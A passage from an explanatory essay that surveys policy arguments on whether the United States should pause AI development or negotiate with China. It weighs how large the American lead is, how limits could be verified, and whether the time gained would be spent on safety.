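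Lifland starts from the same short lead and argues for an agreement. He thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than any American lead, so the United States can't get enough time by slowing down alone. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate with China. If the talks failed, he would have it resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

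His argument depends on there being a serious risk of losing control of AI, and on safety work taking years rather than months. It also depends on the Chinese government being willing to sign and on having a way to check that both sides comply. Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that China isn't racing supports the argument, because a government that isn't racing gives up less by agreeing to limits. Verification is harder. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which inspectors could hardly track. The think tank IFP recommends using the existing dialogue with China to start preparing ways to verify limits.

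Amodei, Parrack and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz think the United States can tolerate at least some delay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that there are other ways to hold China back, including three bills in Congress, and that the American advantage leaves room for reasonable precautions. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times China's computing power, somewhat above the ratio of seven that Epoch AI's figures imply. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* bases a similar argument on a tenfold advantage. These writers give the lead in chips more weight than the lag between models, so their case depends on effective export controls.

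It also depends on companies using the time they gain for safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner made an early version of this argument in 2024, when he wrote that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed the United States would want to do this, that China wouldn't start a war to prevent American superintelligence, and that the United States could then make China accept its terms without unbearable losses.

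The exact lag matters most to people considering a pause of a few months. A 90-day halt looks reckless if the lead is three months but acceptable if it is eight, so a lawmaker's view of it could depend on whether she trusts Raschka's figure or CAISI's. That difference would hardly change the view of Lifland, who wants a pause of years, or of someone who believes even a two-week delay could decide who dominates the world.
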